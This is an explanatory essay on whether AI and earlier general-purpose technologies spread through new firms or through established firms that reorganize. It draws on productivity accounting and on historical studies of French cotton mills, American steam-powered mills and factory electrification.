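# Will AI spread through new firms or through established firms that reorganize?

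## What it means for a technology to spread through new firms or old ones

A general-purpose technology spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and makes further inventions easier. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the current candidate. Such technologies reach the public mostly through businesses, which are either incumbents, already operating in a market when the technology arrives, or entrants, which start there afterwards. Earlier technologies spread through both, in proportions that varied considerably, and the proportions for AI are not yet settled.

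The mix of new and established firms affects how fast a technology spreads. An incumbent already has customers, staff and money, but its equipment and habits suit the old technology, and the pace of change depends on how quickly it gives them up. An entrant can organize its work around the new technology from the start, but it has almost no market share. The mix also affects oversight. A bank or hospital that adopts AI already answers to a regulator and usually employs compliance staff. A new firm doing some of the same work may have no regulator or compliance staff, and may own too little to pay for the harm it causes. Safety rules that work through established firms can therefore fail to cover activity that moves to new ones.

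### When a firm counts as new

The three-part definition of a general-purpose technology comes from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) use it in *General Purpose Technologies* to compare electricity with information technology. They note that most technologies meet each of the three tests to some degree, so a general-purpose technology differs from an ordinary one in how fully it meets them.

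Sorting firms into incumbents and entrants also requires a date for the technology's arrival. Jovanovic and Rousseau use the year the technology reached one percent diffusion in the median sector, which is 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. That threshold is a convention. New York's Pearl Street power station was running by 1882, and mainframe computers predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election, so an earlier date would turn a firm founded in 1885 or 1960 from an incumbent into an entrant. The label also depends on the technology. Amazon, founded in 1994, was an entrant when the internet reached retailing and is an incumbent now that AI has arrived.

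Researchers' measures of whether a firm is new do not always agree. *How Destructive is Innovation?* (Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow, 2019) counts a firm as an entrant until it is five years old. Jovanovic and Rousseau often use a firm's first listing on a stock exchange, because they need data going back to the 1880s. By that measure, Pfizer, founded in 1849, was new in 1944.

### Four routes into the economy

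An establishment is a single place of business, such as a factory or shop, and one firm may own many. The US Census Bureau's *About this Program*, a guide to the official statistics on business openings and closings, defines a firm as all the establishments under one enterprise's operational control. Because firms and establishments are distinct, a technology can spread in four ways.

New firms are one route by which a technology can spread. They are usually expected to adopt early because, as Jovanovic and Rousseau explain, they have sunk no money in the old technology and their organization is more flexible. Most new firms have only one establishment, according to *BDS Methodology*, the technical notes to the Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics. For them, founding a firm and opening an establishment are the same event, so it is easy to forget that the two are separate for larger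 firms.

An old firm can also open a new establishment, keeping its brand, credit and managers without having to use its old building and machines. Hathaway, Schweitzer and Shane (2017), in *The Shifting Source of New Business Establishments and New Jobs*, found that existing businesses opened a growing share of new U.S. establishments over three decades, and that these new locations created jobs at a higher rate than brand-new firms did. Cao, Hyatt and colleagues (2022), in *Firm Growth through New Establishments*, found that the average American firm grew between 1990 and 2014 mainly by adding establishments and much less by adding workers to each one. The pattern was strongest in very large firms.

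Conversion of an existing establishment is harder to observe, because nothing opens or closes. Economists disagree about how far it is possible. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan 2001) reviews a family of growth models in which only new establishments can adopt a new technology, so all the growth it brings must come through entry and exit. In another family, old plants can retool. The American steel industry changed in both ways in the 1970s and 1980s. Many plants opened and closed as production shifted from integrated mills, which make steel from ore, to mini-mills, which mostly melt scrap. Many continuing plants also retooled. The average steelworker's plant had 7,000 workers in 1980 and 4,000 by 1985, and large productivity gains followed.

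Finally, someone can buy an old firm and rebuild it. Mergers and takeovers move buildings, equipment and staff to owners who may use them differently, and Jovanovic and Rousseau cite several studies in which the target's productivity rose after a takeover. The buyer may be old or new, but a new buyer can appear old in official figures. The Census Bureau gives a new firm the age of the oldest establishment it owns at birth, so a start-up that begins by buying a twenty-year-old factory is recorded as a twenty-year-old firm.

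*How Do U.S. Firms Grow?* (Balasubramanian, Dharwadkar and colleagues, 2024) used data on all US firms from 2004 to 2013. Opening new units and expanding existing ones accounted for about 70 percent of firms' gross growth, and acquisitions for about 30 percent. Firms that grew by acquisition were also more likely to survive afterwards, while growth from within was associated with lower survival, though less so in research-intensive industries. These figures cover all growth, whatever technology the firms were using, so they don't show how much each kind of growth helped any particular technology spread.

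### Making, using and reorganizing

Separating firms that make a technology from firms that use it prevents confusion. Intel, founded in 1968, made microprocessors, and the banks, factories and shops that bought computers used them. A technology can come almost entirely from new makers and still spread through old users, who buy it and stay in their own markets. The enormous growth of young technology companies is therefore little evidence of whether the insurers and retailers among their customers are young too. Jovanovic and Rousseau's stock-market data include both makers, such as General Electric and Microsoft, and users, such as Amazon, so a surge of new listings could come from either. In AI, the firm that builds a model is called the developer, and the firm that uses it in a business or product is called the deployer.

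The other distinction is between having a technology and reorganizing around it. Around 1900, many New England textile mills replaced the steam engine with an electric motor that turned the same shafts. In a count of adopters they would look like any other electrified factory, but the work went on much as before. Foster and colleagues cite a similar result for advanced manufacturing equipment in the United States. Plants that had adopted it tended to be more productive, but adoption was only weakly related to changes in their productivity. One reading is that the plants that bought the equipment were already more productive. Either way, the share of firms that report using a technology is a poor guide to how much has changed inside them.

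### Dividing growth between old and new

Since counts of adopters reveal so little, economists often work from the other end. They take the growth in an industry's productivity and ask how much of it came from businesses that were there all along. Productivity here means output per unit of input, which may be an hour of work or a combined measure of labour, capital and materials. The combined version is called multifactor productivity. The standard accounting, in the form that Foster and colleagues prefer, has five terms:

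```
ΔP =   Σ_C  s0 · Δp            within
     + Σ_C  (p0 − P0) · Δs     between
     + Σ_C  Δp · Δs            cross
     + Σ_N  s1 · (p1 − P0)     entry
     − Σ_X  s0 · (p0 − P0)     exit
```

P is the industry's average productivity, weighted by s, each establishment's share of the industry's output or employment. Lowercase p is the productivity of one establishment. A 0 marks a value at the start of the period, a 1 marks a value at the end, and Δ is the change between them. Σ is a sum over a group of establishments, where C is those that operate at both dates, N is those that open in between, and X is those that close.

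The within term is the gain survivors would have produced if their shares had stayed fixed. The between term is positive when activity moves towards survivors that were already more productive than average. The cross term is positive when survivors that improve also grow, and negative when they shrink as they improve, as the steel plants did. An opening adds to growth only if the newcomer is more productive than the industry's old average, and a closure adds to it only if the establishment that disappears was below that average, which is why the closure term has a minus sign.

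Suppose two shops, A and B, both have a productivity of 10, and A has 60 percent of activity while B has 40 percent. B closes. A improves to 11 and keeps its 60 percent, and a new shop, N, takes the other 40 percent with a productivity of 14. Average productivity rises from 10 to 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 14 = 12.2, a gain of 2.2. A's improvement contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 of that gain, and N's entry contributes 0.4 × (14 − 10) = 1.6, or nearly three quarters. B's closure contributes nothing because B's productivity was average.

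If A's owner also owns N and we count firms instead of shops, no new firm has appeared. One existing firm has grown from 60 to 100 percent of activity, and its productivity has risen from 10 to 12.2. The gain is still 2.2, but none of it comes from new firms. If the same owner also had B, the firm's share would not have changed, and the whole gain would fall under "within".

| Term | Counting shops | Counting firms, A's owner also owns N | Counting firms, one owner for A, B and N |
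|---|---|---|---|
| Within | 0.60 | 1.32 | 2.20 |
| Between | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Entry | 1.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Exit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The same facts can support either answer, depending on whether one counts shops or the firms that own them. This ambiguity is greatest in industries with many chains, especially American retailing. The shop may be the better unit for measuring the speed of adoption, since a new shop could start afresh whoever owned it. The owner usually matters more for oversight, because it holds the licence and the assets and sets the rules that staff follow.

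Even the number of establishments is uncertain. Cao, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), in *New U.S. Business Establishments*, linked the records of the two agencies that count them. By 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.6 million more private-sector establishments than the Census Bureau. Part of the gap comes from employers that provide services to elderly and disabled people, since many of these employers are covered only by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Many firms also have substantially more establishments in one set of records than in the other.

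### What the accounting gives, and a rival to it

Foster and colleagues applied the formula to US manufacturing plants between 1977 and 1987, a decade in which multifactor productivity in the average industry rose by about 10 percent. Improvement within surviving plants contributed 48 percent of the rise, the cross term 34 percent, and the between term minus 8 percent. Net entry, the sum of the entry and exit terms, contributed 26 percent. They also tried a variant that is less sensitive to errors in the data because it replaces the starting values in the formula with averages of the starting and ending values. The within share rose to 65 percent, while net entry's share was nearly unchanged at 25 percent. In the example of the shops, the variant divides the 1.6 into 1.16 for N's opening and 0.44 for B's closure, so the total is also unchanged. The choice of formula therefore affects the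 split among survivors much more than the figure for net entry.

The measured contribution of new plants to growth depends much more on the period studied. In one set of US manufacturing figures that Foster and colleagues report, plants less than a year old had 1 percent of employment, while plants opened over a ten-year period had 26 percent by the end of it. New plants also tend to improve with age, as they learn and as the weak ones close. Studies therefore find that entry contributes little to growth measured from year to year but a lot to growth measured over a decade. Net entry also supplies a larger part of growth in downturns.

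The formula also has no term for technology. A new plant may be more productive because of its machines, its managers or its location, and the entry term includes all of these. The formula doesn't separate causes either. If A improved only because N was about to open across the street, the 0.6 still counts as A's own improvement.

Klenow and Li (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Innovative Growth Accounting*. They argue that decompositions of this kind do not follow from an explicit model of the whole economy and can miss innovation that makes a firm bigger without raising its revenue per worker. Their example is Walmart, whose employment grew rapidly while its revenue per worker grew comparatively little. Their own method infers innovation from size. They treat each plant as a product and assume that its share of employment is (q/Q) raised to the power σ − 1, where q is the product's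 quality, Q is an economy-wide quality index, and σ, which is greater than 1, measures how readily buyers switch between products. If σ were 3 and a plant's quality rose 10 percent relative to the index, its share of employment would rise by 21 percent. Their results depend heavily on this assumed link between quality and size, because a plant can also grow for reasons unrelated to quality, such as easier credit.

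Using Census data on nonfarm businesses from 1982 to 2013, Klenow and Li attribute about a third of productivity growth to firms in their first year and about half to firms aged five or under, which employed less than a fifth of workers. Garcia-Macia and colleagues had earlier used the same database for nearly the same years and concluded that most growth came from incumbents. They based this conclusion on young firms' modest share of employment, and they looked only at firms, not at the plants within them.

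The two results conflict less than they seem to. Klenow and Li also find that about 60 percent of growth comes from existing producers improving their own products. When a three-year-old firm improves its original product, the resulting growth counts toward both that 60 percent and the half attributed to young firms. Neither study sorts firms by whether they began before or after a particular technology arrived. In both, a firm founded in 1985 counts as old by 1995, even if its founders built it around the computer.

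## Steam power and cotton spinning, 1800 to 1900

Determining whether a technology spread through new or existing businesses requires records of the technology each business used. Such records survive for a few nineteenth-century industries. In French cotton spinning, the new machines did not suit the old workplaces, so mechanization came through new establishments. American flour and lumber mills could convert from water to steam, and researchers can use census returns to count the ones that did.

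### From cottages to cotton mills

Before mechanization, most cotton spinners were women who worked at home and spun one thread at a time on a wheel. A local merchant supplied the raw cotton, collected and sold the yarn, and often owned the wheels. In the 1760s and 1770s British inventors developed the spinning jenny, the water-frame and the mule, each of which could spin many threads at once. Between 1785 and 1800 the real price of the finest yarn fell from 1,091 pence a pound to 76.

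Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2020), in *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth*, give two reasons why spinning then left the home. The machines almost always needed an outside source of power, usually a waterwheel, so spinners had to work where the power was. The machines were also expensive and complicated, and each worker's task depended on the others', so owners wanted to supervise the work.

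French workshops could build the machines from British designs, but nobody yet knew the best way to run a cotton mill. Cotton had to pass continuously from one machine to the next, so the floor plan mattered. Power had to reach every storey, vibration strained the walls, and cotton dust caught fire easily. Owners also had to work out how to pay workers. A merchant could pay a home spinner by the piece, but in a mill each worker's pace depended on the whole production line. Some owners paid teams, and others hired entire families. British mills did not settle on efficiency wages, which are set above the going rate to encourage effort, until around 1830.

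Experience of home spinning helped little with any of this, and few early mill owners had it. Among the owners of 148 French mills between 1785 and 1815, 62.5 percent were traders, bankers or commercial employees, and about 10 percent came from another industry. The sample probably over-represents large and well-known mills, but it suggests that most adopters owned new establishments and were new to spinning themselves.

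### Why the first mills did badly

To follow the mills over time, Juhász and colleagues combined an 1806 government survey of mechanized spinning with France's first manufacturing census, taken around 1840. Local officials collected the data for both, plant by plant. Hand spinning was done in homes, so every plant in the survey had adopted the new technology. The researchers measured productivity as revenue per worker, adjusted for inflation. The 1806 survey recorded the quantity and quality of yarn but not revenue, so they estimated each mill's revenue by multiplying its output by the official price for yarn of that quality.

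The study compared cotton spinning, which had to reorganize, with metallurgy and paper milling, which did not. Those two industries also adopted new techniques from Britain in these decades, but they had worked in plants for centuries and could fit the new equipment into the way they already organized work. Ironworks replaced charcoal with coal, and paper mills installed a machine for a single step of the process.

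| | Cotton spinning | Metallurgy | Paper milling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of first survey | 1806 | 1811 | 1794 |
| Plants in first survey | 340 | 470 | 520 |
| Plants around 1840 | 528 | 896 | 347 |
| Rise in output per worker | 82% | 68% | 33% |
| Plants that survived to 1840 | 5% | 37.7% | 11.8% |
| Sites with one plant that kept the industry | 13% | 52.5% | 24.6% |

The productivity figures are differences in logarithms, so the 82 percent for cotton means output per worker somewhat more than doubled. This gain came after the mills had mechanized, so it excludes the gain from replacing the spinning wheel.

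Average productivity growth was similar in cotton and metallurgy, but it was distributed very differently across plants. In 1806, a cotton mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th percentile. By 1840 the ratio was 3.2. Productivity rose 3.9 percent a year at the 10th percentile and 1.0 percent at the 90th, as the very bad mills disappeared. In metallurgy and paper milling, both good and bad plants became more productive.

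Juhász and colleagues use a simple model to explain why so many mills performed badly. A mill has to get several things right at once, such as its layout, power supply and management, and one poor choice makes everything else less effective. When nobody knows which choices are right, many mills make at least one serious mistake. Later the worst mills close, and others copy what works.

Surviving floor plans of 59 French mills fit this account. Mills built before 1820 had up to seven floors and ranged in shape from long and narrow to square. Later mills mostly had about three floors and were roughly twice as long as they were wide. In the early survey, mills close to a highly productive mill were much more productive themselves, but this pattern had almost vanished by 1840, when good practice was more widely known.

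In 1806, mills younger than the median age of three years were also 58 percent more productive than older ones, even though the older mills had more experience with the machines. The advantage remained after accounting for the type of machinery, the number of workers and the number of spindles per worker. Owners could retrain workers, but changing a badly designed building was expensive. The newer mills' advantage had disappeared by 1840.

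Since only about one mill in twenty survived, improvement inside surviving mills can explain little of the growth. The survival figure is approximate because mills were matched by the owner's name or by being the only mill in a commune, the smallest French administrative district. A mill that changed hands in a commune with several mills could therefore be counted as one closure and one opening. The last row of the table ignores owners, which avoids this problem, and still shows that most places with a single cotton mill in 1806 had none by 1840.

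The evidence for the link to organization is less direct. The productivity data don't measure how well owners ran their mills, and the floor plans come from a separate and probably unrepresentative sample. Juhász and colleagues therefore rely partly on ruling out other explanations. The pattern persists when they compare mills within the same region, exclude mills with fewer than ten workers, or exclude mills that used the jenny, the oldest machine. They conclude that reorganization is the most promising explanation.

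New establishments brought mechanized spinning to France, but many of the first were inefficient and soon closed, and later ones benefited from their mistakes. If this account is right, having no old equipment or habits to give up was not enough for a new firm to succeed. An investor who understood the advantage of entering later had a reason to wait, which would slow adoption.

### American mills that could convert

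Old flour and lumber mills in America, by contrast, could convert to steam without reorganizing much. A steam engine turned the same millstones and saws as a waterwheel, and the mill bought the same grain or logs and sold the same products. *Gaining Steam* (Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) examines how many old mills converted.

The data were digitized from the surviving handwritten returns of the Census of Manufactures for 1850, 1860, 1870 and 1880, which record each establishment's power source, revenue, industry and county. The sample has about 80,000 observations, each of one mill in one census year, from 689 counties. Research staff linked mills from one census to the next by hand, using the business name, location and products. They did not use the power source, since that would have biased the count of mills that switched.

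*Gaining Steam* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Hornbeck, Hsu and colleagues, includes some background figures that the 2025 version leaves out. Flour and lumber mills earned 20 percent of American manufacturing revenue at the start of the period and made up 60 percent of mechanized establishments. The share of mills using steam rose from 10 percent in 1850 to 40 percent in 1880, though the 2025 version's breakdown, shown in the table below, implies about 45 percent for 1880. The table counts a mill as new if it opened after the previous census.

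| Share of all mills | 1860 | 1870 | 1880 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, using steam | 23% | 28% | 37% |
| New, using water | 56% | 58% | 41% |
| Older, already using steam | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Older, switched from water to steam | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Older, stayed with water | 18% | 11% | 14% |

New mills were about four times as likely to use steam as older mills that had used water at the previous census. In 1860, 29 percent of new mills used steam, compared with 8 percent of those older mills, and both rates rose by more than half over the next two decades. In 1880, new mills made up 84 percent of all steam-powered mills, and mills that had switched to steam since the previous census made up 5 percent. Yet more than half of the new mills in 1880 used water.

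Water power remained attractive because steam was better for only some mills. Hornbeck and colleagues estimate that steam lowered the cost of producing each additional unit by 9 percent but roughly tripled the fixed costs of operating. An engine needed trained attendants and burned fuel all day, however much the mill produced. A large mill could spread these costs over many sales, but a small one often could not.

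The mills that did convert had usually outgrown their stream or lost their right to use it. Frederick Graue, who had built a mill in Illinois in 1852, spent three years refitting it for steam so that he could expand, and the engine later exploded. The Luckenbach brothers in Pennsylvania installed steam engines after a fire destroyed their mill. Many other mills converted when they changed owners, often from father to son. Mills that switched raised their horsepower by more than 50 percent on average, compared with 7 percent for those that stayed with water.

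### Using rivers to test for switching costs

The difference between new and old mills does not by itself prove that switching was costly. Old mills might simply have stood on the best streams, where steam had little to offer. To investigate, Hornbeck and colleagues compared counties with different amounts of potential waterpower. For each stretch of river they calculated:

```
horsepower = 0.1134 × flow (cubic feet per second) × fall (feet)
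```

A stream carrying 100 cubic feet per second over a 10-foot fall could in theory supply about 113 horsepower. Most mills used between 10 and 60. Each county's waterpower is the total potential power of its stream stretches, excluding rivers too wide to dam, divided by the county's area. The comparison controls separately for total water flow, ruggedness, and access to coal and markets, so it depends on how flow and falls happened to combine in each county. It assumes that counties with more and less waterpower would otherwise have developed alike. Nobody can check this directly, though the results held up under many alternative sets of controls.

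In 1850, counties with one standard deviation less waterpower had 65 percent fewer water-powered mills, and the share of their mills using steam was 8.9 percentage points higher. Over the next decade, their steam share rose by 6.8 percentage points more than elsewhere, and their number of mills grew by about 22 percent more. New mills drove this growth. These counties had a 33 percent higher entry rate, and their old mills were 24 percent less likely to survive, even though milling as a whole was expanding.

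Scarce waterpower made new mills about 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to use steam, but it raised the rate of switching among old water-powered mills by only 3 to 5 points. If switching had been free, old mills should have responded much more strongly. Old mills that kept their waterwheels grew no faster than new mills, so greater skill with waterpower does not explain why their owners were reluctant to switch.

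Hornbeck and colleagues treat a mill as new if its ownership had changed completely, so some of their "new" mills may have been old buildings with new owners. But they argue that most closures ended milling at the site. They also point out that a buyer who took over a working waterwheel would have had the same reason to keep it as the seller had, so such sales would make the gap between new and old mills look smaller than it was.

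### How lock-in recurs

Switching costs still mattered in 1880, even though nearly all the original water-powered mills had closed and only 2 percent of the mills then operating had existed in 1850. Hornbeck and colleagues use a three-period model to show why.

In period 1 only water is available. Steam arrives unexpectedly in period 2 at a high price, and in period 3 the price falls, as everyone had expected. Mills differ in productivity. Let G be the extra profit per period that a mill would earn with steam, before paying for the engine. G is larger for more productive mills, because they sell more and so gain more from a lower cost per unit:

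```
G = K × e^((σ − 1)φ)
```

Here φ is the mill's productivity, σ measures how readily customers change mills, and K is the same for every mill. A mill chooses steam when G is large enough:

```
Period 2, new mill:              G ≥ (c2 − w) / (1 + d)
Period 2, water-powered mill:    G ≥ c2 − d·c3 + (1 − d)·k
Period 3, new mill:              G ≥ c3 − w
Period 3, water-powered mill:    G ≥ c3 + k
```

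The price of steam is c2 in period 2 and c3 in period 3. The price of water equipment is w, any further cost of switching is k, and the chance that a mill survives to the next period is d. Because G rises with productivity, each line defines a productivity cutoff.

In period 3, the simplest case, a new mill has to buy a source of power, so it compares G with the difference between the price of steam and the price of a waterwheel. An old mill already has a waterwheel, which it cannot resell, so it compares G with the full price of steam plus k. Its cutoff for G would be higher than a new mill's even if k were zero. In period 2, a new mill also counts the profit it may earn from steam in period 3, while an old mill considers waiting for the price of steam to fall.

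For illustration, Hornbeck and colleagues set w at 2, c2 at 200, c3 at 80, k at 300 and d at 0.1. The four cutoffs, in the order above, are then 180, 462, 78 and 380. They divide the mills productive enough to open into five groups:

| Extra profit from steam (G) | Opened in period 1 | Opened in period 2 | Opened in period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 78 | Water | Water | Water |
| 78 to 180 | Water | Water | Steam |
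| 180 to 380 | Water | Steam | Steam |
| 380 to 462 | Water, then steam in period 3 | Steam | Steam |
| 462 or more | Water, then steam in period 2 | Steam | Steam |

A mill with a G of 100 that opens in period 2 installs a waterwheel because steam is too expensive. In period 3, an identical new mill would choose steam, because its G is above the threshold of 78 for new mills, but the existing mill keeps its wheel because its G is below the threshold of 380 for switching. The existing mill was not one of the original incumbents, and its owner made the best choice available while knowing that steam would get cheaper. This is an example of recurring lock-in, in which each generation of new firms chooses the old technology and switching costs then keep them from replacing it.

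### How much delay switching costs caused

Hornbeck and colleagues measured the effect with a fuller model in which mills compete locally, become more or less productive over time, and decide whether to open, close or switch power source. They chose its parameters so that the simulated mills matched features of the census data, such as the gap in steam use between new and old mills.

Switching from water to steam cost a typical mill an estimated 19 percent of its annual sales, or just over two months of revenue. About 93 percent of this was money already sunk in water equipment, such as wheels, dams and millponds. The evidence for the total is stronger than the evidence for the sunk share, because the model assumes that water equipment had no resale value. This is plausible for a dam, but a different assumption would change the sunk share.

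The simulated share of mills using steam reaches 30 percent in 1854 with no switching costs, in 1877 if switching is impossible, and roughly halfway between those dates with the estimated costs. Hornbeck and colleagues' 2024 version similarly states that steam use would have reached 30 percent a decade earlier without switching barriers. *Gaining Steam* (2024), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, gives more than two decades, but that figure probably reflects the accompanying chart's comparison of no switching costs with high ones.

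In the model, a third of potential steam users in 1850 kept water power only because they already had it. This share falls to a sixth in the long run but does not reach zero, because some small mills always start with water and later become productive enough to want steam.

Nearly all the growth that steam brought went to new mills. In the simulation, steam raises the revenue of later entrants by 144 percent and that of mills already operating in 1830 by 0.2 percent. The older mills lose value overall because competition from entrants reduces their value by more than the option of using steam adds. Abolishing switching costs would not have prevented this loss, since it would also have attracted more competitors. Customers benefited most from steam because they paid lower prices.

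Whether the delay was wasteful depends on whether mills benefited from their neighbours' use of steam, for instance through more local expertise. Hornbeck and colleagues infer such a benefit because revenue in counties with little waterpower grew about twice as fast, relative to other counties, as their model predicts without it. If the benefit was as large as they estimate, a programme in 1850 that spent 1 percent of milling output on buying up old water equipment would have produced a net gain of about 11 percent of output, mostly by encouraging new mills to open. Without the benefit, the programme would have lost money, so the case for intervening depends on an effect they inferred and did not observe directly.

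### When the new technology is cheap to start using

Switching costs do not always slow adoption this much. Hornbeck and colleagues simulated two hypothetical technologies that would each end up with half the market. One, like steam, has a high purchase price and a low cost per unit, while the other is cheap to buy but costs more per unit. They simulated each as the newcomer, keeping the cost of abandoning old equipment in both cases. They measured how long the newcomer took to reach 47 percent of establishments, since its share approaches 50 percent only gradually.

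A newcomer takes 16 years if it is the expensive technology and three years if it is identical to the existing one. If it is the cheap technology, it reaches the same point in its first year.

The difference comes from which technology small new firms choose. If the new technology is expensive to install, they start with the old one, and those that survive and grow are then stuck with it. If it is cheap to install, they start with the new one. Established firms may still be slow to change, but ordinary turnover replaces them quickly. In the simulated milling industry, adoption is delayed only when the new technology is expensive to install and leaving the old one is also costly. Hornbeck and colleagues name cloud computing and large language models as recent technologies that small firms can use without a large fixed investment.

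The figures of 16 years and one year come from a model whose other features are mostly based on nineteenth-century mills. Those mills were numerous and served mainly local customers, and many opened and closed each decade. An industry with less turnover would give new firms fewer chances to spread a cheap technology. The evidence also covers only two industries. Textile mills used a lot of power too, but almost all their 1880 returns are lost.

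The most important limit of the steam case is that steam required so little reorganization. The switching cost of two months' revenue comes mainly from abandoning a waterwheel, and hardly any of it from redesigning the work. In French cotton spinning, new mills had no old machinery to abandon, but many failed because their owners had not yet worked out how to organize production. The American model leaves out this trial and error and assumes that firms already know how to use a new technology, even when the technology is cheap.

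## Electric power in factories, 1890 to 1930

A flour mill could switch from water to steam without changing the rest of the building. Many factories adopted electricity the same way, but the large gains came when owners also changed how power travelled inside the building. This was harder to do in old factories. Historians have long used this difficulty to explain why electricity spread slowly, but newer studies of individual factories and counties suggest that it is only part of the explanation.

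In 1899 electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories. Their share was about 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929.

### From shafts to wires

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes the system that electricity replaced. A single waterwheel or steam engine turned line shafts, metal rods that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the line shafts to shorter shafts, and more belts connected those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafting. The whole system turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. Estimates from the time suggest that the shafting alone absorbed between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. When a line shaft broke, a whole room of machines stopped.

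The earliest electric factories replaced only the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. In 1895 the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drew its power from a dam upriver. Its electric motors stood in the basement near the old steam engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the mill's existing shafts and belts.

With group drive, each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. A new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, chose group drive in 1893, with 17 motors mounted on the ceiling, although General Electric's bid was the highest its owners received. Each department could run or stop independently, and its shafts could point in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that belts from a central shaft could hardly have powered.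 Factories with group drive typically used 20 to 25 percent less coal. They also needed fewer holes in the walls and floors for belts, so fire spread less easily. Insurers often lowered their premiums as a result.

Unit drive gave every machine its own motor. In the 1890s most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines. Each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, so the motors for a group of machines could together need five to seven times the capacity of a single shared motor.

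Lower energy bills could not have justified that expense. Fuel or purchased electricity usually made up 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so even halving it would have cut total costs by 1.5 percent at most. The important savings came from layout. Without shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, so workers spent less time carrying materials. Overhead cranes could run where the shafting had been, and workers could take portable tools to a heavy workpiece. Machines also ran at a steadier speed. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told engineers in 1901 that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker was summarizing manufacturers' own reports, which probably over-represent the successes.

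These gains were sometimes possible in an old building. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into its existing floor space. But toolmakers still designed most machines for belts, and a 1928 textbook described built-in motors as only a trend. Unit drive became the most common form of electric drive only after the First World War, and some older plants kept their electrically driven line shafts until the 1960s.

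### The cost of replacing a plant that still works

In the 1980s, computers seemed to be doing little for productivity. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in a 1990 essay, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, that the same had once been true of electricity. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he wrote that people in 1900 might have said that dynamos, or electric generators, were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

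David's explanation was that the old factories still worked. He and Gavin Wright later blamed slow adoption on "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in Atkeson and Kehoe, 2001, *The Transition to a New Economy After the Second Industrial Revolution*). The owners faced the same kind of switching cost as the owners of water-powered mills, but they had to replace a whole factory. The best electric factories therefore appeared first in fast-growing industries, which needed new buildings anyway.

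Some of Devine's evidence fits this account. Petroleum refiners and makers of transport and electrical equipment increased their output by around 10 percent a year in the first quarter of the twentieth century, and several fast-growing firms complained that shafting was hard to extend. According to a case study of the Scovill Manufacturing Company in Connecticut, the company adopted unit drive mainly for room to expand.

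David's argument is about buildings and equipment, and it shows little about whether their owners were new. Scovill, for example, had been in business since the early nineteenth century. Stock-market listings show that many new companies also appeared in these decades, but not who built the electric factories.

New firms benefited from the growth of electric utilities. In 1909 manufacturers generated the power for 64 percent of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied 57 percent. Utilities had trouble selling to firms that already generated their own electricity, since few would write off working equipment. They did better with firms that were putting up new buildings. Many of these were small manufacturers that could not afford a generator and had often rented floor space with power supplied by a turning shaft. In some places these small manufacturers were the main source of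 growth in demand. From 1905 Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and installed them free. Purchased power lowered the initial cost of using electricity, and in the steam simulations a low initial cost was the condition for a technology to spread quickly.

### Know-how as a reason to wait

An owner who replaces a factory loses what the staff have learned about running it. *Modeling the Transition to a New Economy* (Atkeson and Kehoe, 2006) builds a model around this loss. In the model, each new plant uses the best design available when it opens, and designs improve every year. A plant becomes more productive as it ages, by an amount that depends partly on luck, but it can never adopt a later design. To use one, its manager has to close the plant and open another, which begins with none of the old plant's know-how.

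The simpler 2001 version of the model has these main equations:

```
Output:       y = z · A^(1 − ν) · F(k, l)^ν
Old plant:    V = max[ 0,  d(A) − m + r · E(V′) ]
New plant:    m = r · V(τ)
```

A is the plant's own productivity, which combines its design with learning at the plant, and z is productivity common to all plants. F combines capital k and labour l, and ν, set at 0.85, limits how large a plant can profitably grow. V is the plant's value to its owner, d(A) is its yearly profit before the manager's pay m, and E(V′) is its expected value next year, discounted using r. The owner closes the plant when keeping it open is worth less than zero.

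The last line applies while managers are starting new plants. Preparing a plant takes a manager a year, so competition drives a manager's pay, m, up to the discounted value of a plant with the newest design, τ. As designs improve, new plants become more valuable and m rises. The less know-how a plant has, the sooner it can no longer cover m and closes.

Know-how is hard to observe, so Atkeson and Kehoe infer it from size. In their model, a plant with twice as much know-how (A) as another employs twice as many workers and uses twice as much capital, so both have the same output per worker. In 1988 census data, 20-year-old manufacturing plants together employed more than seven times as many people as brand-new ones. Atkeson and Kehoe take this as evidence that plants learn for at least 20 years. Their method has the same weakness as that of Klenow and Li, who also infer quality from size.

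In the model, design improvements raise output per hour by 1.6 percent a year before 1869, and afterwards designs improve fast enough to eventually raise it by 3.3 percent a year. Plants with the new designs take 46 years to produce half of output in the model, while electric motors actually took about 50 years to provide half of factory horsepower. The rise from 5 to 50 percent takes 19 years in the model and took about 20 in reality, from 1899 to 1919. Adoption in the model starts slowly, speeds up and then slows again because plants differ in how much know-how they would lose by switching. The match with history is more impressive because none of the model's settings came from the history of electrification.

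The match depends heavily on how much plants learn:

| Learning in the model | Years until new designs produce half of output | Years until productivity growth rises by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred from plant size | 46 | 50 |
| 1 percent a year for 14 years, as some earlier studies assumed | 6 | 8 |
| None on average | 4 | 5 |

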